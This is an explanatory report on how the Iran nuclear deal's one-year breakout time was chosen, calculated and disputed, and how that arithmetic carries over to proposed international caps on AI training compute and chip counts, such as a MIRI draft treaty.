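# The one-year breakout time in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, and proposals for a similar measure in AI agreements

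## The limits in the 2015 Iran deal and how they ended

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), or Iran nuclear deal, in Vienna on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In the preface, reproduced in USIP's *The Final Deal* (2015), Iran reaffirmed that it would never seek nuclear weapons. It also accepted physical limits on its nuclear programme, most of them for 10 or 15 years, in return for relief from sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* explains that these limits together kept Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb once it decided to, at about a year. The deal is no longer in force, but AI policy researchers have borrowed the idea of breakout time for agreements that would limit or pause the development of advanced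 AI.

### Enrichment and the two routes to a bomb

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235 and usually 3 to 5%. Nuclear weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%. The same machines can enrich uranium to either level, so even civilian enrichment plants worry other governments.

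Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. Its engineers convert the uranium into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which turns to gas when warm, and feed the gas into a rotor spinning at very high speed. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, concentrate near the wall, so the gas nearer the centre holds a little more uranium-235 than the feed did. Because one machine enriches the gas only slightly, operators link many of them in a cascade, where each stage passes its enriched gas forward to the next and its depleted gas back to the one before. A cascade of IR-1s, Iran's first-generation centrifuges, has about 170 machines.

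Most of the work of enriching uranium to 90% uranium-235 comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If a plant lost none of those 7, it would have to remove about 809 of the other 993 atoms to reach 3.67%. It would then have to remove another 156 to reach 20%, 23 more to reach 60%, and only 4 more to reach 90%. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, but enriching to 20% still takes about 90% of the effort of enriching to 90%, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

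The standard measure of that effort is the separative work unit (SWU):

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln(x / (1 − x))

F, P and W stand for the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the waste, and f, p and w for the share of uranium-235 in each. Making 1 kg of uranium at 3.67% from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3%, takes about 4.7 SWU. The Wisconsin Project, a research group on nuclear arms control, puts the average output of Iran's IR-1 centrifuges at 0.79 SWU a year, so one centrifuge would take about six years to make that kilogram. A year's fuel for Iran's one power reactor, at Bushehr, takes about 100,000 SWU, or a year's output from some 126,500 IR-1s. The same amount of work could produce weapons-grade uranium for about 25 bombs, so a plant far too small to fuel a power station can be large enough for a weapons programme.

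To estimate how much material a bomb requires, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, uses a figure it calls a significant quantity. For highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium enriched to 20% or above, this is 25 kg of uranium-235. *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, converts this to about 28 kg of metal at 90% enrichment, or about 40 kg of UF6. The figure is a convention, and a skilled designer could make a bomb with less.

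A state can also build a bomb from plutonium. Uranium-238 in reactor fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the spent fuel in a step called reprocessing. The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. This route requires no enrichment, because a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium. Iran was building such a reactor at Arak, but it was years from completion, and Iran had no reprocessing plant.

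### The limits one by one

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic arm, publishes the official text of the nuclear measures as *Annex I*. Unless otherwise specified, the durations in it run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016.

| Limit | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | Near 20% until the interim accord of 2013 | 3.67% | 15 years | Uranium |
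| Low-enriched uranium | About 7,150 to 10,000 kg, depending on the count | 300 kg, as UF6 | 15 years | Uranium |
| IR-1s installed | About 18,500 | 6,104 | 10 years at Natanz, 15 at Fordow | Uranium |
| IR-1s enriching uranium | About 9,900 | 5,060, all at Natanz | 10 years | Uranium |
| Fordow plant | About 3,000 IR-1s installed, 700 of them enriching | 1,044 IR-1s, no uranium | 15 years | Uranium |
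| Arak reactor | Unfinished heavy-water reactor | New design, spent fuel shipped abroad | Lifetime of the reactor for spent fuel | Plutonium |
| Reprocessing | No separation plant | None | 15 years | Plutonium |

A 3.67% ceiling allows fuel for power reactors and little else. Iran had enriched uranium to nearly 20% to fuel the Tehran Research Reactor, which makes medical isotopes, and in November 2013 it held 196 kg of that material as gas. Under the interim accord, Iran stopped enriching to that level and diluted the gas or converted it to oxide. The 2015 deal then required Iran to make the oxide into fuel plates, transfer it abroad or dilute it. If Iran could not buy fuel for the research reactor, the other parties would supply new 20% material in batches of about 5 kg, sending each batch only after inspectors had verified the use of the previous one.

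The stockpile cap mattered because producing low-enriched uranium takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. Iran had to dilute any low-enriched uranium above 300 kg to the natural level or sell it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The 300 kg included the fluorine in uranium hexafluoride gas, so the cap amounted to about 203 kg of uranium. Finished fuel from foreign suppliers did not count towards the cap. Fuel made in Iran counted until a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas.

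Published figures for the earlier stockpile differ a good deal, partly because they cover different dates and chemical forms. The Belfer Center's *Decoding the Iran Nuclear Deal* notes that Washington and Tehran each issued a fact sheet when the parties announced the outline of the deal on 2 April 2015. The American one put the stockpile at about 10,000 kg. Other accounts give about 7,150 kg, which is the IAEA's count of low-enriched UF6 in November 2013. For 2015, *Uranium* lists about 7.6 tons as gas and another 2.4 tons as oxide or being converted to oxide. These total 10 tons, so the American fact sheet probably counted both. Elsewhere, the same chapter says Iran disposed of nearly 12 tons "in various chemical forms". The Wisconsin Project counted 8,306 kg of gas in November 2015, out of 16,142 kg that Iran had produced up to then.

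Iran kept 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges running in 30 cascades at Natanz, its main enrichment site. It had to move the surplus machines, including 1,008 of the more powerful IR-2m, into a storage hall under continuous IAEA monitoring, where the IR-1s served as spares. It could test newer models in small numbers, but for ten years it had to do so without accumulating enriched uranium. For the two most advanced models, the IR-6 and IR-8, this meant welding the pipes so that the enriched and depleted streams flowed back together. The restrictions were to loosen in stages. From the end of year 8, Iran could build up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year without rotors, and after year 10 it could build complete machines. Between years 11 and 15, it could replace the IR-1s with better machines, following a plan it gave to the IAEA but did not publish.

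The deal set separate terms for Fordow, a plant near the city of Qom, because it lies deep underground and is hard to reach with bombs. Iran agreed to keep no nuclear material there and to turn the plant into a physics and technology centre. Two cascades, with 348 machines between them, would switch to making stable isotopes for medicine and industry in partnership with Russia, and four more cascades would stand idle. Iran had to remove all the other machines, along with their pipework and electrical cabling.

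At Arak, Iran gave up the original reactor design and agreed to fill the openings of the existing reactor vessel with concrete. The new reactor would run on uranium enriched to at most 3.67% and produce no more than 20 megawatts of heat. Under its conceptual design, attached to the EEAS text, the core would contain about 850 g of plutonium-239 after a cycle of roughly 250 days, about a tenth of a significant quantity. The plutonium's expected purity was 78%, while weapons designers want about 93%. It would leave the country in the spent fuel. Iran also accepted a 15-year ban on working with uranium or plutonium metal, which is used in a bomb's core, and a ban with no end date on computer simulations of nuclear explosions.

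To check these limits, the deal gave the IAEA powers well beyond its usual ones. Iran agreed to accept 130 to 150 designated inspectors, with long-term visas and workspace at its nuclear sites, and to let them into Natanz and Fordow daily if they asked. Instruments in the plants measured enrichment levels as the gas flowed, and electronic seals transmitted their status to the inspectors. To guard against sneak-out, the production of weapons material at secret sites, the deal also had the IAEA monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. If the agency suspected an undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to settle the matter. After that, a commission of the parties had 7 days to advise on a solution, by five votes out of eight if necessary, and Iran had 3 more days to comply, so the whole procedure could take 24 days.

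### From the US withdrawal to the strikes of June 2025

Inspection worked better at declared sites than elsewhere. In *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline*, Schiff (2026) recounts how Iran refused access to military bases, and how critics objected to an arrangement that let Iran take its own environmental samples at Parchin, a site linked to weapons work before 2004. In January 2018 Israeli intelligence obtained an Iranian archive containing documents about undeclared work on explosives and detonators. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal that May, citing the expiry dates of the limits, weak inspections and the lack of terms covering the armed groups that Iran supports.

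Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them step by step from May 2019. It told the IAEA about each step in advance and promised to reverse course if it got sanctions relief, which suggests that it wanted leverage more than a bomb. The Arms Control Association reported that by June 2020 Iran held 1,088 kg of uranium enriched to between 2% and 4.5%, over five times what the cap allowed, and was enriching with several hundred advanced centrifuges as well as its IR-1s. Iran resumed enriching to 20% in January 2021 and began enriching to 60%, far above what any power reactor needs, that April.

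Meanwhile, inspectors could see less and less of the programme. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the deal's extra transparency measures, and by June 2022 it had removed the last of the surveillance equipment installed under them. Cameras had given the IAEA an unbroken record of how many centrifuges Iran was making, and the agency believes the gap since then cannot be filled. Asked in 2023 whether Iran had diverted centrifuges, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said, "We don't know." Schiff cites an estimate covering February 2021 to May 2025. If Iran's production of centrifuges in that period exceeded its installations at declared sites by 10%, it would have over 1,300 advanced machines that nobody outside the country can account for.

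By June 2025 Iran had far exceeded the deal's limits. It had roughly 20,000 centrifuges at declared sites. In addition to its uranium enriched to 60%, it had 184 kg enriched to 20% and 6,024 kg enriched to 5% or below. The underground plant at Natanz had 102 cascades, 66 of them with newer models, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Facilities*. The deal had allowed 30 cascades there, all of IR-1s. Iran was also enriching uranium to 60% at Fordow.

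Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. The strikes destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and may have wrecked centrifuges in the main plant by cutting their power. American bunker-busting bombs hit Fordow. At Isfahan, where Iran processed uranium and probably stored much of its 60% stock, the attacks heavily damaged or destroyed 18 buildings, and American missiles struck the tunnel entrances. Israel also bombed the unfinished reactor at Arak. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that all three enrichment plants known to have been operating were destroyed or badly damaged. The delay to the programme is less certain than the physical damage. An early Pentagon assessment, made with low confidence, put the delay at only months, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission spoke of "many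 years". On 23 June Iran's parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

### The end of the deal and the loss of access

The deal's limits ended legally in the autumn of 2025. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany notified the UN Security Council that Iran was in serious breach, and a month later the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted came back into force. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. On 18 October, ten years after the deal's formal adoption, Iran declared that none of the deal's restrictions still applied. The caps on enrichment level and stockpile had been due to run until January 2031.

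A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks that killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The attacks again hit nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Pakistan's prime minister announced on 14 June that the two sides had reached a memorandum of understanding, but fighting soon resumed, according to Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). Trump signed the memorandum on 17 June, and a ceremony followed in Switzerland on 23 June.

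The memorandum did not restore the 2015 limits. In the text published in Axios' *READ* (2026), Iran reaffirms that it will not procure or develop nuclear weapons, and both sides agree to settle what happens to the enriched stockpile, at a minimum by diluting it on site under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment to a final deal, which negotiators had 60 days to reach. *Iran just basically put its wish list into this* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described that postponement as the agreement's main gap. The two sides also disagreed about inspections from the start. Grossi read the memorandum as requiring access for his inspectors, while Tehran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

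Much of the argument over access concerns the uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA's last figure is 440.9 kg, as of 13 June 2025, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as 10 bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. In June 2026 the agency reported that it could not establish the size or location of Iran's enriched stock, or whether enrichment had stopped (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities*, 2026). Grossi suggested in March 2026 that most of the 60% material was still under Isfahan and Natanz, but he also thought it logical to presume that Iran had moved some before the strikes. Satellite images from June 2025 show convoys carrying blue barrels away from Isfahan, but cannot show what was in them.

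In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under the threat of American attack, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Inspectors had visited one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power reactor at Bushehr, on 12–15 September. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the agency was also growing more worried about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in June 2025 but had never let it inspect. Inspectors had been due there on the day the first strikes began. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". In early December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad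 Eslami, confirmed that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and said Iran's leader had not authorised talks, according to Iranian state television's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (PressTV, 2026).

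## How the one-year breakout time was chosen, calculated and disputed

The one-year figure began as a guess by Gary Samore, who was President Obama's top adviser on weapons of mass destruction until 2013. In a Bloomberg interview of 18 February 2014, *Obama Weapons Expert*, he thought the administration would settle for a deal under which Iran needed a year to produce the material for a bomb. Such a deal would let Iran keep a couple of thousand centrifuges and a much smaller stockpile, and a year's warning would give the United States "more than enough time to destroy the facility". Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, trace the benchmark to this interview, though they date it to January.

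Other people close to the talks considered shorter periods. Robert Einhorn, a State Department adviser on arms control until 2013, wrote a report for Brookings in March 2014 on what a final deal should contain. He proposed limits that would keep breakout time at "a minimum of 6 to 12 months at all times", according to Common Dreams' *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014). At the report's launch, transcribed in Brookings' *Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2014), he credited that range to David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security. Albright had calculated that this range would require limiting Iran to 2,000 to 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges, depending on how much enriched uranium Iran kept.

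On 8 April 2014, Secretary of State John Kerry put Iran's breakout time at about two months and called 6 to 12 months "significantly more", without committing himself to that range (Iran Watch, *Secretary of State John Kerry's Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*, 2014). By 30 October, he had moved to promising "a minimum of a year" (Iran Watch, *Secretary of State John Kerry's Interview at Washington Ideas Forum*, 2014). In *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, issued in April 2015, the White House put Iran's breakout time at that point at two to three months and promised to extend it to at least a year for at least ten years.

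Einhorn's argument supported a long breakout time, but not 12 months specifically. He thought several weeks would be enough if the United States meant to bomb Iran's plants as soon as it detected a breakout. But governments would want to try other means first, because they would lose international support if they attacked too early. They would have to clear up ambiguous evidence, put diplomatic pressure on Iran, take the case to the IAEA's board and the UN Security Council, and impose new sanctions. All this could take many months, perhaps a year or more, with force remaining the last resort. Einhorn said the choice of a minimum would ultimately be "a political judgment". Samore said more bluntly that the administration needed a year "to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies", according to FPRI, an American foreign policy think tank that criticised the measure.

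### The calculation

The simplest version is one division. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimates in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* that it takes about 5,000 SWU to turn natural uranium into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. He puts the output of an IR-1 at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. With the 5,060 machines that the deal allowed, at the upper rate:

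5,000 SWU ÷ (5,060 machines × 1 SWU a year) ≈ 0.99 years

At 0.75 SWU each, the same machines would need about 16 months. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* gives 6.8 months for 9,000 machines, ten months for 6,104 and a year for 5,060. Each works out to about 5,100 machine-years per bomb.

This division ignores the uranium that Iran has already enriched and any machines it might add, both of which shorten the time. It also ignores the weeks or months that engineers would need to reconnect the cascades for higher enrichment. Matthew Sharp, a physicist at the MIT Security Studies Program and a former State Department arms control official, included these factors in a model he published in May 2026 on his blog, strategicsimplicity, in *Coming Up Short*. He calls the model a cartoon, good enough for comparing one deal with another.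 It adds two balances to the SWU formula given earlier, one for the total mass of uranium and one for the uranium-235 in it:

F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

The letters again stand for feed, product and waste, with their shares of uranium-235 in lower case. Combining the two balances gives the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (p − w) / (f − w)

Sharp works backwards from the bomb. If Iran feeds in uranium at 3.67%, takes out 90% product and leaves waste at 1.5%, each kilogram of product needs (0.90 − 0.015) / (0.0367 − 0.015), or about 41 kg of feed. For 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, Iran therefore needs roughly 1,000 kg of 3.67% material. The SWU formula puts the work of this last stage at about 40 SWU per kilogram of product, or 1,000 SWU in all. The 3.67% material itself costs the usual 4.7 SWU per kilogram. (The post gives the waste level for this step as 0.003%, a slip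 for 0.3%.)

Under the deal, Iran would start with 300 kg of 3.67% material and about 5,000 SWU a year of capacity. Producing the missing 700 kg would take about 3,300 SWU. Sharp assumes that Iran would also install two new 170-machine cascades of IR-1s each month. The table shows the stock month by month, counting new machines from the month after Iran installs them.

| Month | Capacity (SWU a year) | 3.67% uranium made (kg) | Stock at end of month (kg) |
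|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 89 | 389 |
| 2 | 5,340 | 95 | 483 |
| 3 | 5,680 | 101 | 584 |
| 4 | 6,020 | 107 | 691 |
| 5 | 6,360 | 113 | 804 |
| 6 | 6,700 | 119 | 922 |
| 7 | 7,040 | 125 | 1,047 |

Iran would have its 1,000 kg by the end of the seventh month. The final 1,000 SWU would take a little under two more months, for a total of about nine. Sharp then adds time to reconfigure the cascades, which brings the total to nearly a year, and admits that this part involves "some hand-waving". He also treats the 300 kg as if it were all uranium, although it includes fluorine. Iran would start with only about 203 kg of uranium, which adds roughly three weeks.

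If Iran began with 1,000 kg of 3.67% uranium, it could skip those seven months. It would need only the final 1,000 SWU, which the same plant could supply in about two and a half months, plus the time for reconfiguration. The stockpile cap therefore accounts for most of the one-year breakout time. In this model, 4,700 of the 5,700 SWU needed to go from natural uranium to a bomb, or 82%, are used to reach 3.67%. Reaching 20% takes about 90%. According to the Arms Control Association, the gas that Iran held near 20% before the interim accord was almost enough for a bomb if enriched further.

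Enriched uranium in the stockpile has already had some of the enrichment work done, so negotiators could allow a larger stockpile in exchange for fewer centrifuges, or the reverse. In Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?*, a former American nuclear security official compares the limits to sliders, because raising one and lowering another can leave breakout time unchanged. The next table uses Sharp's figures and assumes that the plant adds no centrifuges, needs no reconfiguration, and gets 1 SWU a year from each IR-1.

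| Stock of 3.67% uranium | Work left for one bomb | Time with 5,060 IR-1s | IR-1s that would keep the time at ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,700 SWU | 13.5 months | 6,700 |
| 300 kg | 4,290 SWU | 10 months | 5,060 |
| 500 kg | 3,350 SWU | 8 months | 3,950 |
| 1,000 kg | 1,000 SWU | 2.4 months | 1,200 |

The first row exceeds Heinonen's 5,000 SWU because enriching from 3.67% to 90% in one step wastes more uranium-235.

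Published estimates of the breakout time under similar limits differ by several months. FPRI cites a calculation by Albright's institute that 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges and 500 kg of low-enriched uranium would give a breakout time of one year. Heinonen calculated seven to eight months for 6,500 IR-1s and the same amount of uranium, and wanted to know what parameters the US government had used. Analysts disagree about how fast Iran could reconfigure its cascades, how many centrifuges would break in the process and how much material bomb-makers would waste. The US government reportedly ran its own cascade of IR-1s to check its assumptions about their output.

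The stored centrifuges affect the estimate even more. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) accepts the 12-month figure only if Iran left its IR-2m machines in storage during a breakout. If Iran reinstalled them, which the institute thought likely, the time would fall to seven months. Heinonen rates each IR-2m at 5 SWU a year, so the thousand or so in storage could match the output of the whole permitted plant. The deal required Iran to disconnect these machines but not to destroy them, and the institute had earlier been unable to think of a way to disable centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo.

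### How the estimate moved

The one-year breakout time was always going to be temporary. In April 2015 Obama told the American public radio network NPR that in years 13 to 15 Iran might have advanced centrifuges, and that breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". Republican House Speaker John Boehner was among those who cited the remark as proof of the plan's weakness, according to BTPM (2015). In the full answer, published in Iran Watch's *President Obama's NPR Interview on the Iran Nuclear Framework* (2015), Obama defended the deal by saying that breakout time was already only two to three months, so the deal would give well over a decade of longer warning. He added that a later president would have the same military options and know far more about Iran's programme. That August he revised the forecast to "a matter of months", roughly the level before the deal, as TheBlaze's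 *Obama After Deal Expires Iran Could Be a Matter of Months* (2015) reported.

The enrichment plan that Iran had given the IAEA in confidence leaked in July 2016, allowing a firmer estimate. Under the plan, Iran could install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 centrifuges by the end of year 13, with a combined capacity of about 12,500 SWU a year. The Institute for Science and International Security concluded that breakout time would then be four months, rather than the six it had estimated earlier. Sharp's figures give about the same result. With 300 kg in stock, Iran would need another 4,290 SWU, which would take 4.1 months at that capacity. The plan seems inconsistent with the Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, which states that the limits for years 11 to 13 would hold overall capacity steady. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Iran's Breakout Time Drops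 Below Administration Benchmarks* said the same plan would cut breakout time to "a few weeks or less". That looks too short for year 13, when the stockpile cap would still have applied, because Iran would need more than 50,000 SWU a year to finish in four weeks from 300 kg.

Breakout time shrank much sooner, once Iran began to exceed the caps in 2019. By June 2020, the Arms Control Association estimated it at three to six months. The range was wide because Iran's uranium was enriched to different levels and outsiders could only estimate the output of its advanced centrifuges.

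In a 2026 post, Sharp estimates how long breakout would take if Iran accepted the old caps again. He keeps the limits of 300 kg and 5,000 IR-1s but changes how quickly Iran could add capacity once it broke out. In 2025 Iran had been installing about six cascades a month, and its newer machines produce around 6 SWU a year each. Every month of installation would therefore add about 6,100 SWU of annual capacity, more than that of the entire permitted plant. Iran would have its 1,000 kg in just over three months and the weapons-grade material in four to five. Even if it gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium, breakout would take only six or seven months.

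These results depend on Iran having the new centrifuges or being able to make them quickly, and nobody outside the country knows whether it can after two rounds of war. If the strikes destroyed its stored machines and workshops, breakout would take longer. Sharp doubts that anyone could be confident enough of that destruction to base a deal on it. In a *Foreign Affairs* article partly reproduced in QOSHE's *Can Trump Get a New Nuclear Deal With Iran?* (2026), he and Nate Swanson argue that a new agreement needs detailed inspection procedures as well as limits on enrichment and stocks, because neither limit can go below zero.

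### Objections to the measure

Critics of the deal argued that a year could pass before anyone acted. Derasat's *The Iran Time Bomb*, a reposted *Washington Post* article, lists the delays. American intelligence agencies could take months to agree that Iran had broken the rules. The IAEA would spend more months arguing with Iran over access, and the Security Council would spend still more arguing over its response. New sanctions would then need time to hurt Iran's economy. Senator Robert Menendez told Kerry in April 2014 that every earlier round of sanctions had needed at least six months before governments could enforce it. Robert Goldston, a Princeton physicist cited by Chin and Lincy, thought it "illusory" to expect new sanctions to reverse a decision to build a bomb within a year.

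Heinonen's Washington Institute fact sheet divides breakout time into time to detect a violation and time to act on it. If Iran did not hide the violation, inspectors would notice it within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board could act one or two weeks later. If Iran did hide it, inspectors would need environmental samples to confirm it. These take at least two months to analyse, and a second set would take another month. Heinonen expected this to leave three or four months for a response, presumably out of the seven to eight months he estimated for breakout. The final deal reduced this delay at declared plants through continuous measurement of enrichment levels.

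Kerry replied to Menendez that sanctions would not stop an open dash for a bomb, and that the United States would probably "respond immediately". Einhorn pointed out that the aim was to deter Iran from starting. Even a breakout time well short of a year might do that if Iran's leaders expected to be detected early and punished severely. FPRI suggests that a short breakout time might deter better than a long one, since Iran would know that only force could stop it in time, whereas a long one would let it hope to bargain. Chin and Lincy conclude that any one-year limit relies on the threat of military action. That seems right, because a year is plenty of time for an air strike but probably too little for sanctions to change a government's mind.

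A violator might also move too slowly to provoke a response. Heinonen calls this "creep-out" and gives the example of Iran's stock of low-enriched gas, which stayed above the level set by the interim accord. FPRI argues that a stockpile cap is especially vulnerable to creep-out because Iran could stop shipping uranium abroad and blame a technical fault, whereas it would have to install machines to exceed a centrifuge cap. Two deals with the same calculated breakout time can therefore differ in how much warning they give.

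Secret sites are a bigger gap in breakout estimates, which require a known number of centrifuges of known types and so can cover only declared plants. Kerry nevertheless listed covert activity among the four routes to a bomb that the deal would keep at least a year long. Samore, who had first suggested the year, thought an open dash was Iran's least likely course and a secret enrichment plant much more likely. American intelligence agencies also judged this secret route, known as sneak-out, more likely. Einhorn, in a report for Brookings, was less sure. He argued that Iran would have to hide every part of a secret network for as long as it took to build and run, and that the discovery of any part would prove a violation. Iran could instead prepare legally for a breakout at declared sites and risk detection only once it began. It had also failed to keep Natanz, Arak or Fordow secret. He concluded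 that a deal had to deter both breakout and sneak-out. The 2015 deal addressed sneak-out through extra monitoring, which Iran ended in 2021.

Few analysts believed that Iran would risk war for a single bomb. Jim Walsh of MIT called the idea "silly" in Common Dreams. A country with one untested weapon cannot be sure it works, and if it tests the weapon it has none left. Starting from the deal's limits and adding no centrifuges, Iran would need about two years to produce the material for two bombs, according to Sharp's figures. The one-bomb measure is cautious because a more plausible plan would take longer.

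Breakout time covers only the production of enough material for a bomb. Iran would still have to convert the uranium gas to metal, shape a core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association expects this work to take several months or longer, and former American officials have suggested about a year. An Israeli assessment leaked in June 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material and about two years to build a bomb. In 2010 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate that weaponisation, including a missile warhead, would take three or four years. Measuring only the time to produce the material is practical because production is the hardest step and takes place in large plants that inspectors can watch, while the later work is easier to hide and its progress is harder to measure.

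Breakout time also does not measure whether a government wants a bomb. Iran's fell by at least half between May 2019 and June 2020, but the US State Department still judged that Iran was not doing weapons work. The Arms Control Association warns that relying on the measure can make a bomb look inevitable and encourage military strikes, and it recommends combining technical limits with diplomacy on regional security. Obama argued that the United States wanted the limits because it could not count on Iran's intentions changing. Samore shared many of the critics' doubts, but he called breakout time "a political fact of life" and expected it to remain the test of any deal because it was the only way to measure one.

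## Caps on AI training and chips, and the time they buy

Proposals to limit AI by treaty use arithmetic much like the Iran calculation. Companies build models like the ones behind ChatGPT by training them. During training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, in FLOP. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models. The chips are expensive and specialised and come from a handful of factories, so governments could count them much as inspectors count centrifuges.

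| Iran deal | AI agreement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | AI chips | Chips also run finished models for ordinary users |
| SWU a year | Operations per second | None that affects the arithmetic |
| SWU needed for a bomb | FLOP needed for a dangerous model | Physics fixes the SWU, but better algorithms lower the FLOP |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | Existing models, which a violator could train further | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them |
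| Enrichment level | Capability of permitted models | Developers can measure capability only after training |
| Significant quantity | None agreed | Nobody knows how much training is dangerous |

The basic formula is again a division:

Training time = FLOP needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Governments could measure or estimate all three terms in the brackets, but they have no agreed value for the FLOP needed. By contrast, negotiators with Iran could start from 25 kg of uranium-235 and work back to about 5,000 SWU. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, concedes that nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train one, or to train an AI that could automate AI research. "Scaling laws" predict how a model's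 errors in predicting text shrink as training is scaled up, but not what the model will be able to do, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Negotiators would therefore have to choose a cap without knowing how far it is below the dangerous level.

### MIRI's cap on training

In November 2025, MIRI researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt, possibly for decades, progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia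 H100 chips would have to register its chips within 120 days and keep them in monitored facilities. MIRI's *Summary* repeated these limits in May 2026.

The draft separately caps further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. This is the closest it comes to a stockpile limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released many of them openly. No government can recall the released copies or degrade them the way Iran diluted its uranium, so the draft lets people keep using them and limits only their further training.

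Scher and colleagues would rather cap capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They chose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP because they expect models of that size to be safe with current algorithms, with some room for algorithms to improve. This is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. The lower threshold of 10²² FLOP is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

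The limit of 16 chips is a compromise between safety and enforcement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. In a later post, MIRI admitted that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

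The two limits work together, because a cap on hidden chips makes a banned training run impractically slow. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's theoretical speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in FP8, a number format that trades precision for speed. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, 16 chips deliver:

16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

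A run of 10²² FLOP would take them about 7.3 days. The table repeats the calculation for larger runs, including one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the estimated size of the largest run in late 2025. The third column assumes that algorithms have improved enough for developers to get the same capability from a tenth of the FLOP. The last column gives the times for a large data centre using the original algorithms.

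| FLOP needed with original algorithms | 16 chips | 16 chips after a tenfold gain | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 7.3 days | 18 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | 2 years | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | 100 years | 58 days |

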